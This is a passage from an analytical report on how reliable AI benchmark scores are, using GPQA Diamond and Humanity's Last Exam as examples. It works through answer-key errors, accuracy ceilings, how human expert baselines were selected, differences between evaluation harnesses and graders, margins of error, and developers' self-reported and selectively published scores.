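The choice of rule matters so much because reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose three experts check each question, and each independently rejects 5% of the sound ones by mistake. At least one of them will object to about 14% of the sound questions, but two or more will object to fewer than 1%. The one-objection rule therefore overstates the number of errors. Requiring two objections can miss real errors, though, because on a specialised question the lone dissenter may be the only reviewer who knows the subject.

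The two teams also counted different things, so the 18% and 29% figures aren't directly comparable. FutureHouse looked for conflict with published papers, while the organisers counted disagreement among experts, in a set that included health questions. Both figures are far too high for a test on which companies advertise gains of a few points, and neither covers mathematics, HLE's largest subject.

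Zhai and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions on the exam. In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution, and several leading models tried each question eight times. In-house experts then weighed this evidence and approved a question only if both it and its answer looked sound. In this stage, 668 questions passed unchanged.

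In the second stage, two separate expert teams proposed repairs to the questions that looked fixable, without changing what each one was meant to test. In-house experts then chose or combined the repairs, producing 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 stayed labelled "uncertain", each with a note on what kind of specialist could resolve it.

Roughly 900 of HLE's 2,500 answers are either wrong or impossible to confirm. Only 668 questions passed the first stage unchanged, but about half of the others still had valid answers, and many revisions changed only the worked solution, which isn't scored. In mathematics and biology, most of the roughly 900 answers were incorrect, while in physics and engineering the reviewers usually couldn't tell whether the answer was right.

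The scores allow another estimate. Zhai and colleagues ran models on the original exam and on the repaired one, using only questions without images.

| Model | Original HLE | Repaired HLE | Gain on all questions | Gain where the question or answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 7.8 | 29.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 7.9 | 30.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 10.0 | 38.0 |
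| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 11.5 | 39.6 |

If the gain comes only from the changed questions, dividing the fourth column by the last gives their share of the exam. That share is 26% for Gemini 3 Pro (7.8 / 29.9) and between 26% and 29% for the other three. So about a quarter of the text questions had a fault serious enough to need new wording or a new answer, close to the share FutureHouse found in its two subjects.

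One reason for caution is that the models were used to find the faults. Questions were more likely to attract attention if the models' answers differed from the key, and repairing such questions tends to raise scores. Alibaba also makes one of the seven models compared, Qwen3-Max, but its gain of 8.2 points was the third smallest, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

The repairs to HLE raised every score but left the seven models in the published results in the same order, apart from separating two that had tied. On GSM8K, however, Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from bottom to second from top after the invalid questions were dealt with. Leading models get nearly every GSM8K question right, so the flawed questions decide their ranking, whereas the models on HLE still differed by 20 points for reasons other than flawed questions. In this respect, GPQA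 Diamond is now much more like GSM8K than HLE.

HLE's organisers have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 questions that Artificial Analysis now uses. The error rates above apply only to the older exam.

### How sound GPQA's key is

David Rein, who led the work on GPQA, has said that some Diamond questions probably contain mistakes, and has offered a way to estimate the maximum number. His argument starts from the full GPQA collection. After allowing for mistakes the experts admitted making, their rate of agreement with the question writers suggests that at least 74% of those questions are sound.

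Diamond includes only questions whose recorded answer the experts backed, but this doesn't guarantee that every question is sound, because an expert can match a wrong answer by accident or by making the same mistake as the question's writer. Rein therefore estimates that between 74% and 100% of the questions are sound. He thinks accidental agreement is rare and the true figure is near the top of that range, but describes this as an untested intuition.

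The share of flawed questions that survive the check depends on how often the experts share the question writer's misconceptions. As a rough calculation, suppose that 74 of 100 questions from the full collection are sound and 26 are flawed, and that each expert gets a sound question right 80% of the time. Both experts will then match the key on about 47 of the sound questions, which survive. If they match a flawed key only by guessing, with a one in four chance each, fewer than two flawed questions will survive, making up about 3% of the surviving set. If each expert instead shares the writer's misconception half the time, six or seven will survive, or about 12%. People who learned a subject from the same textbooks may well share misconceptions, so the higher figure isn't absurd.

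LabIndex reports that Epoch AI put the share of invalid questions at about 8%, and quotes Epoch as saying that "at least 90% of the benchmark is valid". The quote gives only an upper limit of 10% on invalid questions, so the true share could be lower than 8%.

Direct checks have been small. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) flagged questions where models disagreed with the answer key, and checked three GPQA Diamond questions by hand. One probably has a wrong key, another is ambiguous, and the third lists the same wrong option twice, which doesn't affect the right answer. As these cases show, a flagged question doesn't necessarily have a wrong key, and the paper warns against treating the number of flagged questions as an error rate.

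*Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026), by an independent researcher, puts the share of defective Diamond questions far higher, at 26% or more. The method relied heavily on an AI model to probe the questions, followed by manual review. The report's summary gives several incompatible figures for HLE, with lower bounds of both 47% and 58%, so its numbers deserve little weight. The 26% also includes questions with missing parameters or copying errors, which a good solver can often answer anyway.

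### The accuracy ceiling

These estimates matter because they set the accuracy ceiling, the highest score that a perfectly able model could expect given the errors in the key. Let e be the share of questions with a wrong key, p the model's accuracy on the sound questions, and q the chance that it matches the key on a question where the key is wrong. Then:

score = (1 − e) × p + e × q

A perfect model has p = 1. If the key is wrong but the correct answer is among the four options, the model picks the correct answer and never matches the key, so q is 0. If none of the options is correct, the model has to guess, and q is about 0.25. The ceiling is therefore between 92% and 94% if 8% of the keys are wrong, and between 95% and just over 96% if 5% are wrong.

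Astra scored 96.3%. Assuming that it gets every sound question right, the formula gives the q it would need for each error rate:

| Share of wrong keys (e) | Number of questions | Required q |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 7 | 0 |
| 5% | 10 | 0.26 |
| 8% | 16 | 0.54 |
| 10% | 20 | 0.63 |
| 26% | 51 | 0.86 |

If 5% of the keys are wrong, Astra only needs to match the wrong keys about as often as a guesser would, but if 8% are wrong, it has to match more than half of them. Someone guessing on 16 questions with four options each would have less than a 1% chance of matching nine or more, so luck is a poor explanation. If Astra gets only 99% of the sound questions right, the share of wrong keys it must match (q) rises to 0.65 in the 8% case.

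The simplest explanation for a high q is that e is too high and fewer than 8% of the keys are wrong. Epoch's wording allows for this. The score of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which LLM Reference lists at 96.4%, also fits this explanation, because models from two companies have now passed the supposed ceiling by about the same amount.

But a model can also match a flawed key for good reasons. Rein describes a quantum physics question with faulty wording and an error in one of its formulas. One expert who checked it admitted to a careless mistake, but accepted the recorded answer and pointed out that a solver could have found it by eliminating the impossible options. A physicist who later wrote to Rein also recognized that the recorded answer was correct. An able model could do this too and would deserve the point, so the question shouldn't really count towards e.

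A less flattering possibility is that the model makes the same mistake as the question writer. On the ampule question in HLE, according to FutureHouse, AI search tools often find the same misleading slide and repeat the same wrong answer. A model trained on the textbooks that misled a GPQA writer could repeat the writer's error without searching, and its wrong answer would be marked correct.

The answer key may also have been in the model's training data. A model that had memorised the key would match the wrong answers as readily as the right ones, and q would be close to 1. Questions with wrong keys are therefore useful for detecting memorisation. If a model confidently gives a recorded answer that no sensible reasoning leads to, the question was probably in its training data.

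Rein concludes more generally that, above the ceiling, a rising score increasingly means models are getting better at predicting question writers' mistakes. He thinks this skill may be worth having, but it isn't what people mean when they call a model PhD-level.

The reason for a high q also determines how repairs would change Astra's score. In the 8% case, if Astra answered every sound question correctly, it would score 100% once auditors removed the 16 bad questions. If they instead corrected the wrong keys, Astra would gain credit for the seven or so questions it had unfairly lost, but lose credit for the eight or nine where it had matched the key's mistakes. It would end up with 95.7% at best, slightly below its original score, so repairing a key doesn't always help the top model.

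### What checking costs

GPQA cost about $120,000 to make, not counting Rein's salary. The experts earned nearly $100 an hour on average. Rein roughly allows half an hour to write a question, 15 minutes for each of two expert checks, and 20 minutes for each of three non-experts, or two hours in total, though the non-experts actually spent longer. Most of the questions didn't make it into Diamond, so the cost was about $600 for each one that did.

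Fifteen minutes is a short time to check a question meant to be hard for a specialist. *Every Benchmark is Broken* reports that the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, which models carry out by typing commands into a computer, each received an average of three hours of human review. Spending three hours on every Diamond question at $100 an hour would cost about $59,000, half the cost of making GPQA.

An audit to check the claim about Astra could be much cheaper. Having five experts each spend three hours on each of the seven questions it typically misses would cost about $10,500 and show whether those errors are real. But auditing only the missed questions can't lower the score, because it wouldn't find the points Astra got for matching a wrong key. A fair audit would also include a random sample of the questions Astra was marked correct on, without telling the experts which were which.

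Companies that quote benchmark scores have little reason to pay for checks of the answer keys, and a benchmark's makers have usually spent their money by the time errors are found. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, which *The Epoch Brief* describes as an auditing initiative meant to give people a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. It labels benchmarks as verified, flawed or lacking enough information to judge. Epoch also makes benchmarks and has had to revise one of its own, FrontierMath. A label would warn readers about a badly flawed test, but to interpret a score of 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, they need to know how many answers in the key are wrong, because the score means something different with ten errors than with sixteen.

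## Comparing the score with human experts

Astra scored 96.3% and the experts about 81%, a gap of about 15 points. The experts' figure is a human baseline, which is the score of a described group of people on the same questions under stated conditions. Even with a perfect answer key, the gap is hard to interpret without knowing who the experts were and how they took the test.

### What a human baseline has to state

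McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* what developers should publish about a human baseline. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Their standard covers tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, but its section on human baselines would suit almost any benchmark.

A report should say how many people took the test, what their qualifications and fields were, and how the testers recruited them. It should also say how much time people had, how long they spent on a typical question, which tools they could use, and what reward they got for doing well. The human score needs a margin of error, just as the model's does. If people took a different version of the test from the model, the report should say so.

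It also matters whether the test-takers helped write the test. GPQA's experts checked each other's questions, so those who scored 81% were also writing questions for the same collection. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of experiments, describes its baseline experts separately from the experts who built the test, and matches the baseline experts to questions by field.

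GPQA does fairly well against this list because its makers paid people in the right field to check each question. But some of these checkers were still working towards a PhD, and each check took only about 15 minutes by David Rein's rough estimate.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduced tests in which models answer questions about pictures. Of these, 52 reported no human baseline. Another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people took the test, and only one stated a time limit.

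Kang and colleagues then measured how much the testing conditions affect human scores, using 960 questions from ten of these tests. In the hardest condition, people saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, and they got 67% right. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81%. Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat the first score and six beat the second, so seven were above human level in one condition and below it in the other. Most of the papers leave out these conditions. The 14-point difference doesn't carry over to GPQA, because people taking a chemistry exam have much longer than 80 milliseconds to look at a question.

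Developers' reports have similar gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports on three leading models. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human scores for its six chemistry and biology tests, but Reed and colleagues found them in other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three tests, and on the other three the difference was plausibly within the margin of error. However, the human scores for one of the six, a virology test, came from a harder version in which people had to find every correct option, while Gemini had to pick only one. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the easier version and 44% on the harder one.

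### How the selection rule shapes the 81%

The experts' answers also helped determine which questions went into GPQA Diamond. A question qualified if both experts gave the answer in the key, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake.

Let f be the share of questions that both experts got right. On the rest, exactly one of the two was right, so:

expert accuracy = f + (1 − f) / 2

An accuracy of 81.3% gives f = 0.626, so both experts were right on about 124 of the 198 questions and only one was right on the other 74. Under the rule, the experts' score couldn't have fallen below 50%, however badly they did on the full collection.

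An invented example shows how much the rule can raise the experts' score. Suppose two experts answer 100 equally hard questions, and any expert has a 65% chance of getting each one right. On average, both will be right on about 42, only one will be right on 46, and both will be wrong on 12. Suppose the benchmark's makers keep the 42, plus 25 of the 46 (a number chosen to match the real result). The two experts gave 109 right answers out of 134 on these 67 questions, or 81%. New experts would average 65% on the same questions, which are no easier than the ones left out. The first two score higher only because the makers discarded many of the questions that one or both of them got wrong.

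Real questions vary, and the rule also removes some that are badly written or have a wrong answer key. That should help new experts, who would also see the final wording, whereas GPQA's first checker saw a draft. But Diamond favours questions that non-experts missed, and these are probably harder for experts too. New experts could plausibly score well below 81%, but the rule alone doesn't show how far below.

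*Humanity's First Exam* reports human accuracy before and after a similar filter. Four people tried each of 315 candidate questions, and 80.3% of their answers were correct. Questions that fewer than three of the four answered correctly were dropped. On the 136 questions in the final exam, the same people's accuracy was 90.8%. Some of that rise is real, because the filter removed harder questions, but some comes from discarding questions that people happened to get wrong.

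GPQA's rule has the opposite effect on the non-experts' score, because Diamond includes a question only if at most one of the three non-experts answered it correctly. Their score on Diamond therefore can't be higher than 33.3%, so the 34% that Artificial Analysis gives must come from the larger collection, like its 65% for experts.

The filter can even make people look worse than chance. If three people guess on 64 four-option questions, on average nobody will be right on 27, one person will be right on another 27, and two or more will be right on the remaining 10. The rule keeps the 54 questions that at most one person got right. On those, the guessers gave 27 right answers out of 162, or 17%, but new guesses on the same questions would average 25%. A very low non-expert score on Diamond would therefore exaggerate how hard the questions are for outsiders.

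### A second group of experts

The best check is to give the finished questions to experts who played no part in choosing them. When OpenAI launched its o1 model in 2024, it recruited people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. Its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 was the first model to beat them, but doesn't say how many experts took part, how long they had, or whether they answered only questions in their own field.

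OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) puts the "expert baseline" on GPQA at 70% but gives no source for it. The figure is probably the 2024 group's score, since it doesn't match the 65%, 74% or 81% from GPQA's own checks.

If so, the new experts scored 11 points lower than the original ones, as the selection effect would predict. But they might also have been less motivated or answered questions outside their specialities. OpenAI published too little about the group to separate these explanations.

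In 2024, whether OpenAI could say o1 had beaten the experts depended on the baseline. o1 scored 77.3% on average, above the 70% expert baseline but below the 81% one. Its scores varied widely by subject, from 92.8% in physics to 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. If the experts were about equally good in all three, o1 was ahead of them only in physics. OpenAI warned that o1 was not "more capable than a PhD in all respects".

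The choice matters much less for Astra, which is 15 points above one baseline and 26 above the other.

### Which expert the model has beaten

The 81% score on Diamond combines the results of physicists, chemists and biologists who each answered questions in their own field. One person taking the entire test would do much worse.

OpenAI's results make it possible to estimate how much worse. The overall scores of o1 and an older model, GPT-4o, are weighted averages of their scores in the three subjects. Weights of about 47% for chemistry, 43% for physics and 10% for biology fit both models. Suppose an expert gets 81% in their own subject and 34% in the other two, the non-experts' score on the larger collection. A chemist would then get about 56% overall, a physicist about 54% and a biologist about 39%.

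So a model that scores 60% could beat any one of these people across the three sciences and still be worse than each of them in their own subject. Breadth is useful to someone who wants a single assistant for many kinds of questions, but a laboratory deciding whether to rely on a model instead of its chemist needs to know how they compare in chemistry, ideally from separate human and model scores for that subject.

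Even within one field, "expert level" could mean the typical expert or the best one. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in designing AI experiments, uses the best. Its experts were 24 researchers with directly relevant experience, who were paid to study the topic for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two people attempted each task, with the same computing budget and time limit, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. Taking the best attempt on GPQA Diamond would give the experts 100%, because at least one of the two experts answered each included question correctly.

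Testers also differ on who counts as an expert. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, models have "far surpassed PhD-level expertise" in chemistry and biology. The institute's expert baselines are 48% on its private chemistry test and 38% on its biology test, although it also says that biology PhD holders average 40–50%. The people tested had PhDs or what the institute considered equivalent experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. Someone could work in policy for many years without learning the laboratory techniques that the tests cover.

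Some testers give each expert only questions in their own speciality. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison for a test on handling human pathogens. Beam scored 61% on the full test, while 31% was enough to beat the median biologist on questions chosen to match that biologist's expertise. This comes closer to comparing the model with specialists, but the model and the biologists answered different sets of questions, so differences in difficulty could explain part of the 30-point gap.

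Even well-qualified experts can get such low scores. In *DeepFact* (2026), PhD-level specialists checked claims in AI-written research reports on subjects in which they had published. They were right only 60.8% of the time, even though they knew their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. A specialist working alone for a limited time can make many mistakes, so a model that scores "above PhD level" on a hard test may still be unreliable.

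### Humanity's Last Exam has no measured baseline

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the paper on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), describes a "marked gap" between models and the "expert human frontier". But neither the main text nor the table of results includes a human score. The expert reviewers rated and improved the questions, which is different from taking the exam.

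*ReThinker* (2026) says that human experts average above 90% on HLE, but doesn't say who took the test. That average is hard to believe, because about a quarter of the text questions were seriously flawed, and experts who answered those correctly would often be marked wrong. Dan Hendrycks, who led the HLE project, used a much lower threshold, telling Fortune (2025) that once models scored over 50%, it would be safe to say humans had met their match.

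Claude Fable 5's score of 55.5% is above Hendrycks's threshold for expert level and far below ReThinker's. Neither threshold comes from a published test of people, so the score can't show whether the model is above or below expert level.

Measuring a human baseline would be expensive because HLE covers more than a hundred subjects, and few people could answer many questions outside their own. At $100 an hour, hiring two specialists for an hour per question would cost $500,000 for all 2,500 questions, as much as the exam's prize fund.

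### Whether selection can explain the 15-point gap

The baseline is flawed, but selection can't explain Astra's 15-point lead over the experts, because the selection rule makes the experts look better than they were. Correcting for it would lower the human score and widen the gap. The 70% from OpenAI's experts, if it comes from new people taking Diamond, also suggests a lower human score.

Time and care are better explanations. The two experts gave 396 answers to the Diamond questions between them, and about 74 were wrong. At Astra's error rate, about 15 would have been wrong, so the experts would have had to avoid about 59 of their mistakes, or four in five, to match it.

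That may be possible, because each of those 74 answers had to involve a clear, demonstrable mistake for the question to get into Diamond. On the full collection, GPQA's makers raised the experts' score from 65% to 74% by not counting mistakes that the experts could explain. Doing the same on Diamond would raise the experts' score from 81% to nearly 100%, which is higher than Astra's.

It would also be too generous, because the experts explained their mistakes after seeing the answers, when it is easy to describe something one never knew as a slip. People make slips at work too, so a model that makes fewer has a real advantage. But if most of the 74 were slips, the gap reflects how carefully the experts worked in a quarter of an hour more than how much chemistry or physics they knew.

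To test this, new experts would need to answer the final versions of questions in their own speciality, with an hour per question and a bonus for correct answers. Hiring two experts per question at $100 an hour would cost about $40,000 before bonuses. If they scored around 80%, the claim that Astra beats specialists on these questions would be much stronger, while a score of 95% would mean that most of its lead had come from the time limit. For now, the evidence supports only the claim that Astra gets more of these questions right than a typical specialist does in about 15 minutes, which is narrower than "above PhD level".

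## Running the test and working out the margin of error

Astra's 96.3% comes from one firm's software and one set of 198 questions. Different software, or another 198 questions of the same kind, would probably have given a slightly different score. If the score could shift by a point or two, a lead of that size over another model may not reflect a real difference in ability.

### Prompts, options and answer letters

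Testers don't agree on how to ask a multiple-choice question. Epoch AI looked at four code libraries used to run GPQA Diamond and found four different prompts, only two of which tell the model to think step by step. The libraries also have different default temperatures, from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is.

Epoch then ran gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, with several prompts and temperatures. The model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread of about 12 questions. But scores varied by about as much when Epoch kept the settings the same, so the experiment doesn't show that the prompt's wording mattered.

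The order of the four options can matter if a model tends to pick a particular letter when guessing. Vals AI prints the same sample question in both of its prompts, with the right answer at C in one and at D in the other. Liquid AI, another AI developer, describes a stricter approach on its page *GPQA Diamond*. It shuffles the options once and keeps that order for every model, so any advantage from favouring one letter at least stays the same from run to run.

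Software that extracts the answer from a model's response can mark a correct answer wrong. The search pattern that Vals AI prints requires brackets around the letter, so a model that writes "The correct answer is C" gets no point even if C is right. Epoch AI found that Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond over 16 runs, below the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch attributes the low score to the model repeatedly breaking the required format. If the answers the software could read were right at least 25% of the time, it must have failed to read at least 40% of all the model's answers.

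Current models follow instructions much better than earlier ones, but near the top of the scale a few unreadable answers can change the ranking. Two in one pass would lower Astra's score by a full point.

### Cut-off answers and tools

Testers usually reach a model over the internet, through its developer or another company that hosts it. Epoch AI ran several downloadable models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts to find out how much the host matters. It tried each failed request up to three times before marking the question wrong.

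Scores varied between hosts for every model. Some hosts returned empty answers, and others cut answers off before the limit they advertised. The larger version of gpt-oss needed more than 32,000 tokens for some questions, which several hosts didn't allow. One host never received the setting for reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high. These failures are unrelated to how much science a model knows. On its public results pages, Epoch normally reruns failed requests until the errors are gone.

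Tools can change a score far more than prompts do. On SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix bugs in real software, Epoch reports that changing the harness shifts scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The harness has this effect because it determines which files the model can open, which commands it can run and what it sees when something fails. GPQA doesn't require models to open files or run commands, so its scores are easier to compare between testers.

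Testers can compare models by giving them all the same plain harness. To find the most a model can do, they use the best harness available for it, usually a commercial product, but the results are then hard to compare with anyone else's.

Technical problems can also remove questions from a test. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for two of its models because of trouble with the software environments. The full score could differ by several points, depending on how the models would have done on the missing 23.

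### When a language model does the marking

HLE-Diamond still uses a second language model to mark its free-text answers, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. On the original Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis allowed a small tolerance for numerical answers so that they wouldn't be marked wrong for harmless rounding.

A grading model can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. Let s be the score that a perfect grader would give, a the share of right answers the grader rejects, and b the share of wrong answers it accepts. Then:

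recorded score = s × (1 − a) + (1 − s) × b

Suppose a grader marks 2% of right answers wrong and 2% of wrong answers right. A model with a true score of 55.5% gets 55.3%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. A true score of 96.3% becomes 94.4%, because most of the answers are right and so most of the errors lower the score. A true score of 5% becomes 6.8%, because most of the errors raise it. A grader that looks accurate on a test of medium difficulty can therefore distort scores on a very hard or nearly saturated one.

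Measured error rates for these graders are hard to find. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three of its grading models with a newer one, GPT-5.6 Luna. It chose Luna for "strong agreement with human judgment", but its announcement gives no figure for that agreement.

The switch gives some idea of how much the choice of grader matters. Most models' scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index changed by less than a point, and the largest change was a rise of 2.7 points for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. The firm updated a banking test at the same time, so the new grader may not be the only cause. The Index is also an average, which hides changes on single tests. HLE-Diamond now makes up 10% of it, so a five-point change on that test would move the Index by only half a point.

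Software that marks a model's code by running it can also make errors. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the system that marks SciCode, a test of scientific programming, so that correct programs would no longer fail for being slow.

### The standard error

Even with perfect marking, a score depends partly on which questions are in the test. The standard error measures how far the score would vary by chance if someone repeated the test with similar questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from an endless supply of possible questions, so the score on the sample estimates the score on the whole supply.

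If each answer is either right or wrong, the formula is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the score and n is the number of questions. For Astra:

√(0.963 × 0.037 / 198) = 0.0134

The standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or 2.6 points, so Astra's range is 93.7% to 98.9%. If people repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true figure.

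This simple formula works less well close to 100%, where a score has more room to fall than to rise. Wilson's method, a common alternative, gives a range of 92.7% to 98.2%. Both ranges are narrow compared with the 15-point gap between Astra and the human experts. The experts' score has a standard error of roughly 1.7 points, based on two answers per question, so the gap has a margin of error of about 4 points. The selection rule makes this a rough calculation, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap.

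The interval accounts only for chance, not for errors in the answer key or for a model that has already seen the questions. Adding more questions with the same faults would narrow the interval without making the score more accurate.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which is not true when groups of questions share the same material. Miller cites DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong. Allowing for this tripled the standard error for one Anthropic model, from 0.44 to 1.34. GPQA's questions stand alone, so the problem should be small there, although questions by the same writer may have something in common.

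### Why repeated runs only help so much

A model can give different answers to the same question on different tries, so testers run the test several times and average the scores. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond.

Repeating the test doesn't add any new questions, though. Miller divides the uncertainty into two parts:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance between tries / K) / n

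The variance is the square of the standard error, and K is the number of tries at each question. More tries reduce the second part and leave the first unchanged. If a benchmark happens to contain unusually many questions that suit a model, the model benefits in every run.

In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly across the questions, from 0 on the hardest to 1 on the easiest. Running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and running it four times cuts the variance by half. Even unlimited runs would remove only two thirds of it.

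How much repeating the test reduces the standard error of Astra's score depends on the pattern of its mistakes. With five passes, the standard error would stay at 1.3 points if Astra missed the same seven or so questions every time, but would fall to 0.6 if it had the same small chance of missing each question. The true figure is probably between the two, so 1.3 points is the cautious estimate.

A common mistake is to treat five passes through the 198 questions as 990 separate questions. Putting n = 990 into the formula gives 0.6 points no matter how the mistakes are spread across the questions, which is too small unless every question is equally hard for the model. The correct method is to average the five tries at each question first, then calculate how much the 198 averages vary.

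The margin of error is largest on small tests. Artificial Analysis gives each model five tries at the 40 hardest problems in CritPt v2, but only one at the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond. For a score near 50%, a single pass has a standard error of about 8 percentage points on the CritPt problems and 1.6 on HLE-Diamond. Five tries at each CritPt problem will reduce the error, but not as much as one try at 200 different problems would.

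Miller advises against lowering the temperature to 0 to remove the variation between tries, because this changes the model being tested. If the model has a 60% chance of choosing the right answer at its normal temperature, it may choose that answer every time at 0, while an answer with a 40% chance may never appear. This removes the variation between tries but makes scores vary more from question to question, and repeating the questions can't reduce that variation.

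### Comparing two models question by question

Artificial Analysis measured 95.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, one point behind Astra. On a 198-question test, a one-point lead is two questions.

Someone who has only the two scores can combine their standard errors:

standard error of the difference = √(1.34² + 1.50²) = 2.0 points

The lead is therefore one point, give or take nearly four. The scores don't show which model is better.

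But both models answered the same questions. A question that is hard for both lowers both scores but has little effect on the difference between them. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, in which the tester subtracts one model's result from the other's on each question and works out the standard error of those differences.

Here is an invented case. Model A gets 191 of the 198 questions right in a single pass, and model B gets 189.

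| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right | Standard error of A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| B misses A's seven questions and two more | 2 | 0 | 0.7 points |
| A and B miss completely different questions | 9 | 7 | 2.0 points |

A's lead is the same in both rows, but its margin of error is much smaller when the models tend to miss the same questions, as they usually do to some extent.

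A two-question lead is still very little evidence that one model is better. If the models were equally good, each question on which they differed would be like a coin toss. Two tosses come up the same way half the time, but six do so only about 3% of the time. To meet the usual 5% standard on a single pass through the test, a model therefore needs a lead of at least six questions, or three points, even if it gets every question right that the other model does. The top ten models in Vals AI's table are all less than three points apart.

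Miller also calculates the smallest difference a test can reliably detect. With 198 questions, raising the number of tries per question from one to ten reduces the smallest difference the test would detect 80% of the time from 13.2 points to 7.5. The calculation contains an arithmetic error, and its stated assumptions actually give 12.9 and 6.8. These figures apply to models whose chance of success varies widely between questions. Two models scoring near 96% disagree on far fewer questions, so the test could detect smaller differences between them, but their scores also have almost no room to differ.

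### Developers' own scores against reruns

Companies have an interest in reporting high scores for their own models. To check for this bias, Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight models, the best it had tested from each developer, with the results of its own runs. Seven of the published scores came from the developers themselves. The one for Mistral Large came from an outside tester whose results Mistral had endorsed.

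| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference | Epoch's standard error | Excess needed to raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
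| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 5.3 |

Epoch found no significant difference for any of the eight models. It concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores, and that none of the eight models seemed to have gained from tricks such as taking a vote over many answers.

The last column, which is 1.96 times the standard error, shows how weak the test is. OpenAI could have added three more points to GPT-5's published score without the test detecting it. The test would miss an exaggeration equal to the figure in that column about half the time, because chance would often make the gap look smaller. An exaggeration would have to be between 5.6 and 9 points, depending on the model, for Epoch to catch it 80% of the time. The study is good evidence against large exaggerations, but companies advertise much smaller improvements.

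Six of the seven self-reported scores are higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. That could easily be chance, or developers might know better than outsiders how to run their own models. Vals AI measured 85.6% for GPT-5 and 69.4% for Llama 4 Maverick, both within half a point of the developers' figures, which is also evidence against deliberate inflation.

If developers published their results for each question, Epoch could use a paired comparison to detect much smaller differences between its scores and theirs, without any more runs. Epoch's standard errors allow for chance in which questions are in the test, but the developers used the same 198 questions, so most of that chance variation affects both scores equally.

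There is at least one large discrepancy outside the eight. Anthropic claimed 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got 55%, plus or minus 3, over 16 runs. Epoch believes different settings caused the gap, but it couldn't identify which ones because testers often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

Artificial Analysis ran the test behind Astra's 96.3% itself, so the figure doesn't depend on OpenAI's honesty.

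### Choosing which scores to publish

A company can also mislead people by publishing only its good scores, even if they are all accurate. Suppose two equally good models take 20 different tests, and the difference between their scores on each test has a standard error of two points. If one model's developer publishes only the five results that most favor its model, that model will appear to lead by about 2.4 points on average.

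Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model. Even AIME 2025, the most popular test, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Someone choosing between two new models would often have had few scores in common to compare.

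Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others put it under reasoning, and xAI at one point listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Baack and colleagues also counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had fully or partly created and then used on its own models.

This doesn't prove that companies hide bad results. A new test may appear in only one announcement because it came out the week before, and a developer may build its own because nothing suitable exists. The study also left out model cards, the technical documents that often accompany a release, where companies may report more scores. To measure how much choosing which results to publish makes a model look better, researchers would need to see the unpublished results.

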